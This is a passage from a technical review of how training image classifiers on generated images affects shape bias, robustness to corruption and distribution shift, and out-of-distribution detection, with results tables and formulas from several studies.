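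Fine detail matters more when classes have similar outlines. When Geng and colleagues added generator flaws to real photographs, even weak flaws lowered accuracy at identifying aircraft models, but only fairly strong ones did much harm on ImageNet.

### Why the score can rise without better shape recognition

The textures in the cue-conflict test come from real photographs. A network that has learned fur and skin only from generated images may fail to recognize real elephant skin and so give fewer texture answers, which raises its shape bias even if it is no better at recognizing shapes. The patch experiments support this explanation, since they show that texture learned from generated images transfers poorly to real ones.

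A lack of texture variety alone would not push a network toward shape. If every generated elephant had the same skin, that skin would be an excellent cue during training and the network would probably rely on it, but the cue would be missing from real photographs. Texture would be useless during training only if different classes had similar surfaces, as they might if a generator gave everything a smooth finish. Either problem could produce the same shape bias.

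The template models may have become better at recognizing shape. CLIP's 80 templates ask for sketches, paintings and sculptures as well as photographs, so an object's surface changes while its shape stays roughly the same. This resembles the repainted ImageNet of Geirhos and colleagues. The caption models' low score is harder to explain, because captions hardly improved texture in the experiments of Adamkiewicz and colleagues. Separate counts of shape and texture answers for each model would show whether shape recognition improved, but Singh and colleagues report only the ratio.

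### Shape bias and robustness

The generated-only models cope poorly with noise, blur and similar damage, which suggests that shape bias alone does not make networks robust. On one set of corruptions, the largest generated-only CLIP model kept 31% of its normal accuracy, while its real-image counterpart kept 52% despite a lower shape bias. A CLIP model trained on a mixture of real and generated images also kept 52%, with a shape bias of 0.60, so adding real images restored the robustness and left the shape bias almost unchanged.

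Across the twelve SynViT-B models, shape bias and the share of accuracy kept under corruption have a correlation of about 0.89. But the template models account for much of this correlation, and training on degraded images could explain their robustness, since CLIP's templates include requests for blurry, pixelated and badly compressed photographs. Among the models trained on 16 million images, the caption model had a lower shape bias than the class-name model (0.45 against 0.56) but kept slightly more of its accuracy under corruption (0.44 against 0.42).

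Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the effect of shape bias from that of varied image styles. They trained a small ResNet on ordinary photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, adding either repainted photographs or edge maps, which are line drawings extracted from photographs. On 400 images whose shape and texture conflicted, the edge-map network gave 155 shape answers, compared with 144 for the repainted-photograph network and 63 for an ordinary one. Only the repainted photographs made the network considerably more robust. The researchers concluded that varied styles make a network robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product.

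*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. Networks with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no major exceptions. Among networks not trained to resist deliberate attacks, shape bias was related only to accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other stylized images, and only moderately. It did not predict robustness to corruption.

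The same study found that networks able to use some fine detail generally did better, except against deliberate attacks. The benefit leveled off, and even the network that used fine detail most could classify only 9% of images from that detail alone. The result is a correlation, but it suggests that the detail lost in a generator's decoder may be useful in practice.

Jaini and colleagues provide another counterexample to the idea that shape bias brings robustness. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise diffusion models use, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, but its accuracy on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images barely changed (0.56 to 0.57). When they also added noise to the test images, shape bias reached 78% and accuracy fell to 0.43. Some newer work, such as *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), still reports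 gains in both, but a high shape bias alone is weak evidence of robustness.

### Using the generator as the classifier

The highest shape biases come from a different method, in which the generator itself classifies the image and nobody trains a classifier on its pictures. Jaini and colleagues did this with two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion:

1. Add random noise to the test image.
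2. For each class, have the generator remove the noise with the prompt "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name.
3. Compare each result with the original image, and repeat with different amounts of noise.
4. Choose the class whose results are closest on average.

In symbols, with $x$ the test image, $x_t$ its noisy version and $\tilde{x}(x_t, y_k, t)$ the generator's reconstruction for class $y_k$, the prediction is

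$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y_k, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the random noise, $t$ sets its amount, and $w_t$ is the weight given to each amount. Imagen reached a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%. Parti, a generator that builds images piece by piece and can compute the probability of an image directly, reached 92%. Imagen and Stable Diffusion also came close to human accuracy on the distorted images. The researchers think diffusion models learn to focus on overall form because the noise hides fine texture. The method is too slow for practical use because the generator has to process the image at least once for every class.

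A classifier trained on the generator's images does not acquire this ability. Stable Diffusion scored 93% as a classifier, while the SynViT-B models trained on its images scored between 33% and 71%. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, suggest that this is because an ordinary classifier can stop learning once a few cues separate the classes in its training data, whereas a generator has to account for the whole image.

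One study trained generators from scratch on the same labeled data as ordinary classifiers and compared the two on five tests with shifted data, four with images and one with text. The generators did better on all five. On Waterbirds, where a bird's background is a misleading clue to its type, the generator was right on 79.4% of the hardest group of images, compared with 32.9% for the best ordinary classifier. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the generator led by only half a percentage point.

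## Accuracy on shifted and corrupted test images

The effect of generated training images on accuracy depends on how the test images differ from ordinary photographs. Classifiers trained only on generated images lose much more accuracy than other classifiers when photographs are noisy or compressed. On sketches and cartoons, they sometimes match classifiers trained on real images, and they handle unusual backgrounds about as well.

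### Noise, blur and other damage

Singh and colleagues tested their thirteen models on ten kinds of artificial corruption. Five came from ImageNet-C: shot noise (graininess like that in low-light photographs), motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression. The other five, from the 3D corruption set, covered fog, camera movement and faulty focus. The table pairs each generated-only model with a real-image model of the same type.

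| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Five ImageNet-C corruptions | Five 3D corruptions | Average of all ten | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1% | 48.1% | 57.8% | 53.0% | 66.1% |
| SynResNet50 | Generated | 42.9% | 6.4% | 22.3% | 14.4% | 33.5% |
| ViT-B | Real | 76.8% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 53.6% | 69.7% |
| SynViT-B | Generated | 51.0% | 21.6% | 29.1% | 25.4% | 49.8% |
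| MoCo v3 | Real | 76.7% | 50.4% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 70.8% |
| SynCLR | Generated | 80.5% | 40.4% | 59.4% | 49.9% | 62.0% |
| CLIP | Real | 68.3% | 40.6% | 50.6% | 45.6% | 66.8% |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 55.1% | 17.4% | 29.7% | 23.5% | 42.6% |

Relative robustness is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps:

$$R_{\text{cc}} = \frac{\text{average accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

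The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is necessary because the models start from very different clean accuracies. Corruption lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 27.2 points for the real-image ResNet-50 and 28.5 points for SynResNet50, but the first kept two thirds of its clean accuracy and the second kept one third. The ratio should be read together with the accuracies themselves, because a model with very low clean accuracy can still keep most of it.

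SynCLR comes closest to its real-image counterpart, but its results depend heavily on the type of corruption. It was slightly ahead of MoCo v3 on the 3D corruptions but ten points behind on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Training its final layer on real photographs did not protect it from noise and compression.

Training on real images does not guarantee robustness either. MAE, a self-supervised model trained on real photographs, kept only 51.0% of its accuracy, about the same as SynViT-B.

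Differences in training recipe could explain some of the gap for the supervised models, but not for the CLIP models that Fan and colleagues trained with matching settings. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, increasing the training set from 64 million to 371 million captions raised the relative robustness of the model trained on real images from 0.44 to 0.52, but that of the model trained only on generated images rose only from 0.29 to 0.31.

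Singh and colleagues also tested attacks that change every pixel by a tiny amount chosen to mislead the network. Under the simpler of their two attacks, ViT-B classified 27.4% of images correctly and SynViT-B 8.8%. SynCLR scored 7.3% and MoCo v3 13.2%. MAE again scored lowest, at 0.7%, so accuracy under attack depends on the training method as well as the images.

### Are generated images too clean?

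Singh and colleagues' explanation is that real photo collections already contain noise, blur and compression, so a network trained on them learns to handle these flaws. Generated images lack them. Results with the 80 CLIP templates, some of which describe degraded photographs, give this idea some support. With 16 million training images, SynViT-B's relative robustness on ImageNet-C was 0.54 with the templates and 0.42 with class names. The templates' varied styles could also explain this difference.

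A direct test would be to train two copies of the same network on the same generated images, one with the images unmodified and one with added noise, blur and compression, and then compare their accuracy on types of corruption left out of training. The reverse experiment would be to remove damaged photographs from a real training set and check whether robustness falls. A third test would be to evaluate on corrupted images the classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on real photographs passed through a generator's encoder and decoder. If those classifiers were also fragile, the decoder would be part of the cause. No one seems to have published any of these tests for text-to-image training sets.

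The closest experiment is in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, by Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025). They note that few studies have examined how generated images affect corruption robustness. They worked with small images and repainted some of the generated ones in the style of random paintings. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, classifiers trained only on generated images were most robust when every training image was repainted.

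Repainting also made the images less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images lies from a reference set in a network's representation, rose from 17.7 to 39.1. The researchers argue that repainting replaces flawed generated textures with arbitrary ones, which forces the network to rely on shape. Singh and colleagues offer a different explanation, but the experiment cannot separate the two because repainting also makes the images less clean.

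Singh and colleagues did not measure calibration on corrupted images, so the effect of corruption on confidence is also unclear.

### An early claim about natural shifts

Bansal and Grover (2023) argued early on, in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, that adding generated images to real ones helps with natural shifts. They generated 1.3 million images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using CLIP's 80 templates as prompts, and trained five types of network on real images, generated images or both. Adding the generated images raised accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R by about 15 points on average and on ObjectNet by about one point, but made little difference on ordinary photographs or ImageNet-V2.

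They also fine-tuned the generator on ImageNet photographs and repeated the experiment with one network, a ResNeXt-50:

| Training images | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 78.4% | 68.5% | 25.0% | 42.2% | 40.6% |
| Generated | 32.4% | 26.2% | 21.6% | 37.4% | 19.4% |
| Generated after fine-tuning | 38.1% | 28.0% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| Real + generated | 78.4% | 66.5% | 40.1% | 56.2% | 39.4% |
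| Real + generated after fine-tuning | 78.0% | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.5% | 37.5% |

Fine-tuning made the generated images more useful for recognizing ordinary photographs, but removed most of their benefit on sketches and artworks. That benefit seems to come from pictures that the generator learned from the web and that ImageNet lacks. In a 100-class experiment consistent with this explanation, accuracy on sketches was 28.4% with real images alone, 27.9% after adding images from a generator trained only on ImageNet, and 48.4% after adding Stable Diffusion's images instead.

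Prompts account for much of the gain. Some of the 80 templates describe the kinds of pictures found in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. On the 100 classes, the prompt "a photo of a" plus the class name raised accuracy on sketches from 28.6% to 35.7%, while "a rendition of a" raised it to 46.3%. The test therefore partly measures whether a network recognizes styles it has already seen. Conventional methods can also produce much of the gain. DeepAugment, which distorts real images with a neural network, reached 45.2%.

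Bansal and Grover also reported effective robustness, which compares a classifier's accuracy on a shifted test set with the accuracy expected from its ImageNet score:

$$\text{ER} = A_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(A_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here $\beta$ is a straight line fitted to standard classifiers. The generated-only networks had an average effective robustness of 49.9 points on ObjectNet, although the ResNeXt-50 classified only 19.4% of the images correctly. The line must therefore predict an impossible accuracy of around −30%. These scores are of little use for judging generated-only networks, whose ImageNet accuracy is probably too low for the line to apply.

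### Newer generators on the same test sets

Bartkowiak and colleagues tested their ResNet-50 classifiers on four shifted sets. The first table covers 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each. "Released" is the fast generator as published. "Base first" means the slow base model does the early steps and the fast generator finishes. "Add-on" is their trained replacement for the first step. The ImageNet-R column covers only 19 of the classes, and the ImageNet-A column only 15.

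| Training images | Ordinary | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1% | 66.1% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 4.3% |
| FLUX.2-klein, released | 17.1% | 15.4% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein, base first | 39.9% | 34.9% | 16.3% | 22.6% | 2.8% |
| FLUX.2-klein, add-on | 43.8% | 37.4% | 22.5% | 27.9% | 3.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein's base, unguided | 45.1% | 37.4% | 23.0% | 30.3% | 3.7% |
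| SD-Turbo, released | 18.3% | 14.9% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| SD-Turbo, base first | 36.4% | 28.8% | 11.1% | 13.7% | 3.8% |
| SD-Turbo, add-on | 43.7% | 36.8% | 12.7% | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, unguided | 49.8% | 41.0% | 18.6% | 26.4% | 2.8% |
| Z-Image-Turbo, released | 14.0% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Z-Image-Turbo, add-on | 35.1% | 30.0% | 12.9% | 13.2% | 2.1% |

Every classifier kept between 79% and 90% of its ordinary test accuracy on ImageNet-V2, whatever images it was trained on, so the accuracy gap between classifiers trained on real and generated images barely changes. On sketches, however, the gap can reverse. The classifier trained on images from the unguided FLUX.2-klein base was 32 points behind the real-image classifier on ordinary photographs but two points ahead on sketches.

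All the prompts in this experiment asked for photographs, so requests for drawings cannot explain the result. Accuracy on sketches also depended on the generator. The add-on versions of FLUX.2-klein and SD-Turbo produced classifiers that were equally accurate on ordinary photographs but scored 22.5% and 12.7% on sketches, respectively.

The next table shows the effect of adding generated images to 500 real photographs per class. The classifier trained only on real photographs ran for as many steps as the others, so the comparison is fair.

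| Training images, 100 classes | Ordinary | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only, trained as long | 78.8% | 67.0% | 21.6% | 31.0% | 3.8% |
| Real + FLUX.2-klein, released | 78.7% | 67.8% | 23.7% | 33.3% | 5.1% |
| Real + FLUX.2-klein, add-on | 80.4% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 5.1% |
| Real + SD-Turbo, released | 79.3% | 69.0% | 25.9% | 33.9% | 5.1% |
| Real + SD-Turbo, add-on | 82.2% | 70.1% | 29.0% | 36.9% | 4.9% |

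The researchers then repeated the comparison on all 1,000 classes, using about 1.28 million generated images. The mixed sets also included the full real training set. In this comparison, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover 200 classes.

| Training images, 1,000 classes | Ordinary | V2 | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein, released | 8.4% | 7.1% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein, add-on | 34.2% | 29.0% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.3% |
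| SD-Turbo, released | 12.7% | 10.5% | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| SD-Turbo, add-on | 32.1% | 27.1% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Real only, trained as long | 76.7% | 65.2% | 24.4% | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Real + FLUX.2-klein, released | 76.0% | 64.5% | 24.0% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Real + FLUX.2-klein, add-on | 76.5% | 65.0% | 27.7% | 27.9% | 2.6% |

These results match Bansal and Grover's findings about where generated images help, but the benefit on the full dataset is much smaller. The add-on's images improved accuracy by 3.3 points on sketches and 2.5 on ImageNet-R, but lowered it by 0.2 on ordinary photographs. Images from the released fast generator slightly lowered accuracy on all five test sets.

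Bansal and Grover trained every ImageNet classifier for 40 epochs, so those with twice as many images also had twice as many training steps. The extra steps are unlikely to explain their larger gain, because in Bartkowiak and colleagues' 100-class experiment, longer training on real images raised accuracy on sketches only from 21.1% to 21.6%. The photograph-only prompts are a more likely reason.

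The generated-only classifiers did relatively worse on 1,000 classes than on 100. Sariyildiz and colleagues found the same with Stable Diffusion. Several of their 100-class models beat the real-image model on sketches and ImageNet-R, but their 1,000-class model trailed on every test set. Fan and colleagues found, however, that models trained on far more generated images could beat real-image models on sketches and ImageNet-R, especially with the 80 templates, but not on ImageNet-V2.

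Choosing the generated images more carefully may also help. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on generated images until its accuracy on real validation photographs stopped improving. They then steered the generator toward images the classifier was unsure about, added these to the training set and continued training. Their classifiers beat those trained on real images by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The method addresses the shortage of ambiguous images that may cause overconfidence, though the paper's main results concern accuracy. It also needs some labeled real photographs to decide when to generate more images.

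Training images can also be generated to target particular shifts. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on generated images with deliberate changes in appearance improved its ImageNet-R accuracy by more than 10%.

### Unusual places and swapped backgrounds

A network may recognize an airplane partly by the runway beneath it. Singh and colleagues tested for this reliance on surroundings with FOCUS, about 21,000 photographs labeled by object, time of day, location and weather. They divided a model's accuracy on images with one or two uncommon attributes, such as a forest location for an airplane, by its accuracy on images with none.

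A second test used images with the object cut out and pasted onto a background from another image, of either the same class or a different one. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these two versions.

| Model | Accuracy kept, one uncommon attribute | Accuracy kept, two | Same-class background | Different-class background | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 87.0% | 81.4% | 5.7 |
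| SynResNet50 | 62.3% | 44.5% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 8.5 |
| ViT-B | 67.2% | 49.7% | 87.5% | 79.6% | 7.9 |
| SynViT-B | 66.1% | 50.3% | 77.0% | 71.6% | 5.4 |
| MoCo v3 | 62.3% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 9.5 |
| SynCLR | 70.0% | 58.4% | 86.6% | 80.4% | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 76.8% | 63.1% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 5.9 |
| SynCLIP | 71.5% | 54.4% | 71.2% | 65.8% | 5.3 |

On FOCUS, the generated-only models did about as well as their counterparts or better, except for SynCLIP. Generators can put objects in places where people rarely photograph them, which may help. SynResNet50's prompts combined each class with many kinds of scene, so the background was a weak cue to the class. Varied scenes cannot be the whole explanation, because SynViT-B kept as much accuracy as ViT-B after training on images generated from class names alone. Captions worked best among the prompt types Singh and colleagues compared. With two uncommon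 attributes, the model trained on 16 million images generated from captions kept 59% of its accuracy, compared with 50% for class names and for templates.

The background gap is measured in percentage points, so it favors weaker models. Accuracy drops under corruption have the same problem, which is why relative robustness is needed there. SynCLIP's gap is smaller than CLIP's, but its loss relative to accuracy on same-class backgrounds is larger (7.5% against 7.1%). SynResNet50 lost 19% by this relative measure, against 6.5% for the real-image ResNet-50. SynViT-B still did slightly better than ViT-B (7.0% against 9.0%), and SynCLR did better than MoCo v3.

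### ObjectNet

There are few results for ObjectNet, a test set of oddly placed household objects. Bansal and Grover's ResNeXt-50 trained only on generated images was less than half as accurate on it as the one trained on real images, and adding generated images to real ones left accuracy about the same. In their 100-class experiment, the mixed training set raised accuracy from 42.3% to 47.5%, but only 13 of those classes appear in ObjectNet.

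Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, got a more encouraging result by fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-18. They used Stable Diffusion to generate images of objects against unusual backgrounds or with unusual textures and materials, and kept the images that other models classified correctly. Adding these to the ImageNet training data gave 26.1% accuracy on ObjectNet, compared with 24.8% for adding more ImageNet photographs and 21.5% for adding nothing. The gain over adding real photographs is small, and the prompts covered the classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Bartkowiak and colleagues reported ObjectNet results, so the effect of newer generators on this kind of shift is unknown.

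### Why ImageNet-A is hard for every model

ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network scores low on it by design. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes that many of the images have partly hidden objects, odd angles or unusual brightness, unlike the clear, centered objects that generators tend to produce.

The test images were selected because networks trained on real images misclassified them, so a network that makes different mistakes should have an advantage. Bartkowiak and colleagues' classifiers trained only on generated images showed no such advantage. They scored at most 3.8%, while the real-image classifiers in the same experiments scored between 2.5% and 4.3%. With scores this low and only 15 classes in the 100-class version, differences of a point or two mean little.

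The difference can be larger with other architectures. Fan and colleagues' ViT-B scored more than twice as high on ImageNet-A when trained on real images as when trained on generated ones.

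## Detecting images from unknown classes

OOD detection deals with images that belong to none of the model's classes, unlike the damaged photographs and sketches in the previous section. The simplest detector rejects any image whose top probability falls below a threshold.

### A threshold on the top probability

A confidence threshold detects unknown classes only if the model is less confident on them than on known ones. Training on overly typical images inflates confidence, so more unknown images clear the threshold. The earlier wolf-and-dog classifier, for example, has a score of $2x$ after training on real photographs and $8x$ after training on overly typical generated ones. Suppose foxes look halfway between the two classes, so that $x$ averages 0 for them with a standard deviation of 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the version trained on real photographs accepts 27% of foxes and 48% of real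 wolves and dogs, while the version trained on generated images accepts 78% of foxes and 87% of real wolves and dogs.

In this example, raising the threshold to 0.99985 makes the second version accept the same pictures as the first, but a developer would need real photographs to find that number. The inflation does not change the order of the pictures, so both versions have an AUROC of 0.64 and an FPR@95 of 0.92.

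With more than two classes, inflating the scores can also change how images rank by top probability. For example, if one image has two plausible classes with scores half a point apart, and another has five plausible classes with the top one a full point above the other four, their top probabilities are 0.62 and 0.40. Multiplying all scores by four raises these to 0.88 and 0.93, so the second image now looks safer to accept.

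### Results for generated-only models

Singh and colleagues applied this rule to their thirteen models, with ImageNet's classes as the known classes. The table covers the ten models most relevant here, and each cell gives AUROC, then FPR@95.

| Model | Training images | SUN scenes | Places scenes | iNaturalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.60 |
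| SynResNet50 | Generated | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.67 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.86 |
| ViT-B | Real | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.45 | 0.84 / 0.59 |
| SynViT-B | Generated | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.76 |
| MAE | Real | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| MoCo v3 | Real | 0.84 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.35 | 0.87 / 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | Real | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.09 | 0.91 / 0.37 |
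| SynCLR | Generated, final layer on real | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.83 / 0.63 | 0.95 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.48 |
| CLIP | Real | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.88 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.76 |

SynResNet50's FPR@95 of 0.86 means it accepts 86 of every 100 unknown images. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would accept 95. The ResNet-50 trained on real images accepts 60, which is much better but would still be a poor safeguard on its own.

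SynCLR detects unknown classes about as well as the good self-supervised models. It benefited from a final layer fitted on real photographs and from training on generated images of concepts from sources such as WordNet and Wikipedia. These concepts cover much more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so SynCLR was probably trained on generated versions of many things that count as unknown in this test. DINOv2, trained on 142 million real images, may have a similar advantage.

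Of the two CLIP models, SynCLIP has the lower average AUROC but accepts slightly fewer unknown images at the 95% setting. When training settings were matched, the CLIP model trained only on generated images also accepted fewer SUN scenes than the one trained on real images at all four dataset sizes (75 of 100 against 82 at the largest), despite being 11 points less accurate. The weakness in detecting unknown classes is therefore mainly in the supervised models.

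### How much accuracy explains

SynResNet50 and SynViT-B misclassify about half of real ImageNet photographs, and networks tend to assign low confidence to images they misclassify. Images from unknown classes should also get low confidence, so the detector cannot separate them from the misclassified images.

Two large studies of models trained on real images differ on how strongly accuracy correlates with detection of unknown classes. Tu and colleagues found a strong correlation among 51 CLIP models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, but only when the models were trained on the same source of image-caption pairs. Models trained on LAION and WIT, the two sources in the study, followed separate trends. The correlation was weaker for standard ImageNet classifiers and unclear for CLIP models fine-tuned directly on ImageNet.

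Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detection methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, using eight sets of unknown images. The networks were all trained on the same real ImageNet photographs but with different recipes. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was close to zero (0.04). It was 0.38 among networks less accurate than the standard one (76.2%) and −0.08 among the rest. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.891 for the standard network.

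The results are compatible if the effect of higher accuracy depends on how it was achieved. Tu and colleagues' CLIP models differed in size, design and amount of data, while the most accurate networks in the other study gained their extra accuracy from heavier regularization. Krumpl and colleagues found that such training compresses the network's internal representation and narrows the range of its top scores, so known and unknown images overlap more. Calibration predicted detection performance little better than accuracy did. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports a correlation of −0.17 between ECE and AUROC, which came almost entirely from networks trained to resist deliberate attacks.

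The supervised generated-only models have accuracies between 43% and 60%, in or below the range where accuracy did help. Krumpl and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how much. Across their networks, the top-probability rule had an average AUROC of 0.907 when the known images were ones the network had classified correctly, and 0.677 when they were ones it had got wrong. Overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by accuracy $a$:

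$$\text{AUROC} \approx 0.907\,a + 0.677\,(1-a)$$

For the real-image ResNet-50, which has 80.1% accuracy, this estimate gives 0.86, matching the value Singh and colleagues measured. For SynResNet50, which has 42.9% accuracy, it gives 0.78, but they measured 0.70. For the ViT-B pair, it gives 0.85 and 0.79, compared with measured values of 0.84 and 0.74. On this estimate, lower accuracy accounts for a little over half of each gap. The split is only approximate because the two constants come from real-image networks and other test sets.

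The different versions of SynViT-B are harder to reconcile with an explanation based on accuracy. These are the results for the models trained on 16 million images:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | FPR@95 on SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Class name and caption | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| 80 templates | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Captions improved accuracy by nine points and nearly halved the calibration error, yet the model accepted just as many unknown scenes. The templates also improved both, but detection got worse. FPR@95 depends heavily on the least confident 5% of known images, so AUROC might show a benefit that FPR@95 does not. Singh and colleagues report only FPR@95 for these models.

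### Training recipe and background scenes

SynViT-B was trained with mixup, which may explain part of the difference in detection that accuracy does not. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments on real photographs, mixup lowered average AUROC from 0.891 to 0.841, and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, lowered it to 0.797, although both raised accuracy. Mixup's five-point drop is half the gap between SynViT-B and the real-image ViT-B, but this compares results from two architectures. The training objective also matters, since MAE, which learned from real photographs by filling in missing parts of images, accepted more unknown images than SynViT-B.

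SynResNet50 may have another handicap, though this is an inference that Singh and colleagues did not test. Its prompts took their background scenes from Places365, which is also one of the test sets. During training, the network saw generated kitchens and forests only in pictures with a definite class label, so it may have learned to answer confidently whenever it sees such a scene.

Relative to the real-image ResNet-50, SynResNet50's AUROC fell by 0.14 on SUN, 0.15 on Places and 0.19 on iNaturalist. If the scene prompts were the main cause, it should have fallen most on SUN and Places, the two scene datasets. SynViT-B, trained on images generated from class names alone, also lost the most on iNaturalist, with falls of 0.05 on SUN, 0.08 on Places and 0.15 on iNaturalist. But SynResNet50's AUROC fell more than SynViT-B's by 0.09 on SUN and 0.07 on Places, and by only 0.04 on iNaturalist. This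 pattern fits a modest effect of the scene prompts on top of a larger general weakness. The two networks also differ in design and number of training images, so a clean test would require retraining SynResNet50 without the scene names.

Singh and colleagues used only the top-probability rule, but other detectors depend less on whether the classifier is right. One measures the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest training images. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, its AUROC was 0.891 for correctly classified images and 0.840 for misclassified ones. Another, GRAM, compares feature statistics from several layers of the network, and its AUROC was 0.897 for both groups. These methods look attractive for a classifier that is wrong half the time. If the classifier was trained only on generated images, however, the features of every real photograph might be far from those of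 its training images. Comparing features with a small collection of real photographs instead would avoid that.

### Generating images for the model to reject

Generators can also help detection directly by supplying examples of images to reject. Earlier work, known as outlier exposure, trained classifiers on images from outside the known classes, which someone had to collect and check for overlap with those classes. The most useful outliers fall just outside the known classes and are hard to describe in a prompt.

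Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, avoided the prompt. Their method, Dream-OOD, works as follows:

1. Train an image encoder on real photographs of the known classes, so that each photograph's representation lies close to the vector that Stable Diffusion uses for its class name.
2. Find photographs at the edge of the known data, meaning those farthest from their neighbors.
3. Add random noise to their representations several times and keep the result that lies farthest from the known data.
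4. Give that vector to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name, and save the picture.
5. Train the classifier on the real photographs as usual, with a second loss that teaches it to separate them from the generated pictures.

The second loss uses the energy of an image, $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is low when at least one class score $z_k$ is high. A small network turns the energy into a probability $q(x)$ that the image belongs to a known class, and the full loss is

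$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta\,\Bigl(-\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-q(x))]\Bigr)$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the rejection task. At test time $q(x)$ replaces the top probability as the detection score.

Using 100,000 generated outliers, 1,000 per class, reduced FPR@95 from 0.802 to 0.403 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 0.481 to 0.388, and accuracy on the known classes hardly changed. The outliers have to be close to the known classes. When Du and colleagues prompted for the 900 ImageNet classes outside the subset, the AUROC on ImageNet-100 was 0.878, lower than the 0.900 of the plain top-probability rule. Adding too much noise in step 3 also made the outliers too remote to help.

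Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) targeted the boundaries between classes more precisely in *BOOD*. They nudged each photograph's representation step by step until the classifier's prediction changed. They then took the representations that needed the fewest steps, pushed them slightly past the boundary and turned them into pictures. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *GOOD* that small changes to such representations have unpredictable effects on the picture. They instead used gradients from the classifier to steer the denoising process toward pictures with lower likelihood or rarer features. The table gives results for a ResNet-34 on ImageNet-100, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and a set of textures. ReAct clips unusually large activations and uses no outliers. NCIS is another diffusion-based method from 2024.

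| Method | FPR@95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.481 | 0.900 | 87.6% |
| ReAct | 0.412 | 0.916 | 87.6% |
| Dream-OOD | 0.388 | 0.920 | 87.5% |
| BOOD | 0.354 | 0.924 | 87.9% |
| NCIS | 0.339 | 0.933 | 87.2% |
| GOOD, energy score only | 0.308 | 0.928 | 87.2% |
| GOOD, combined score | 0.177 | 0.963 | 87.2% |

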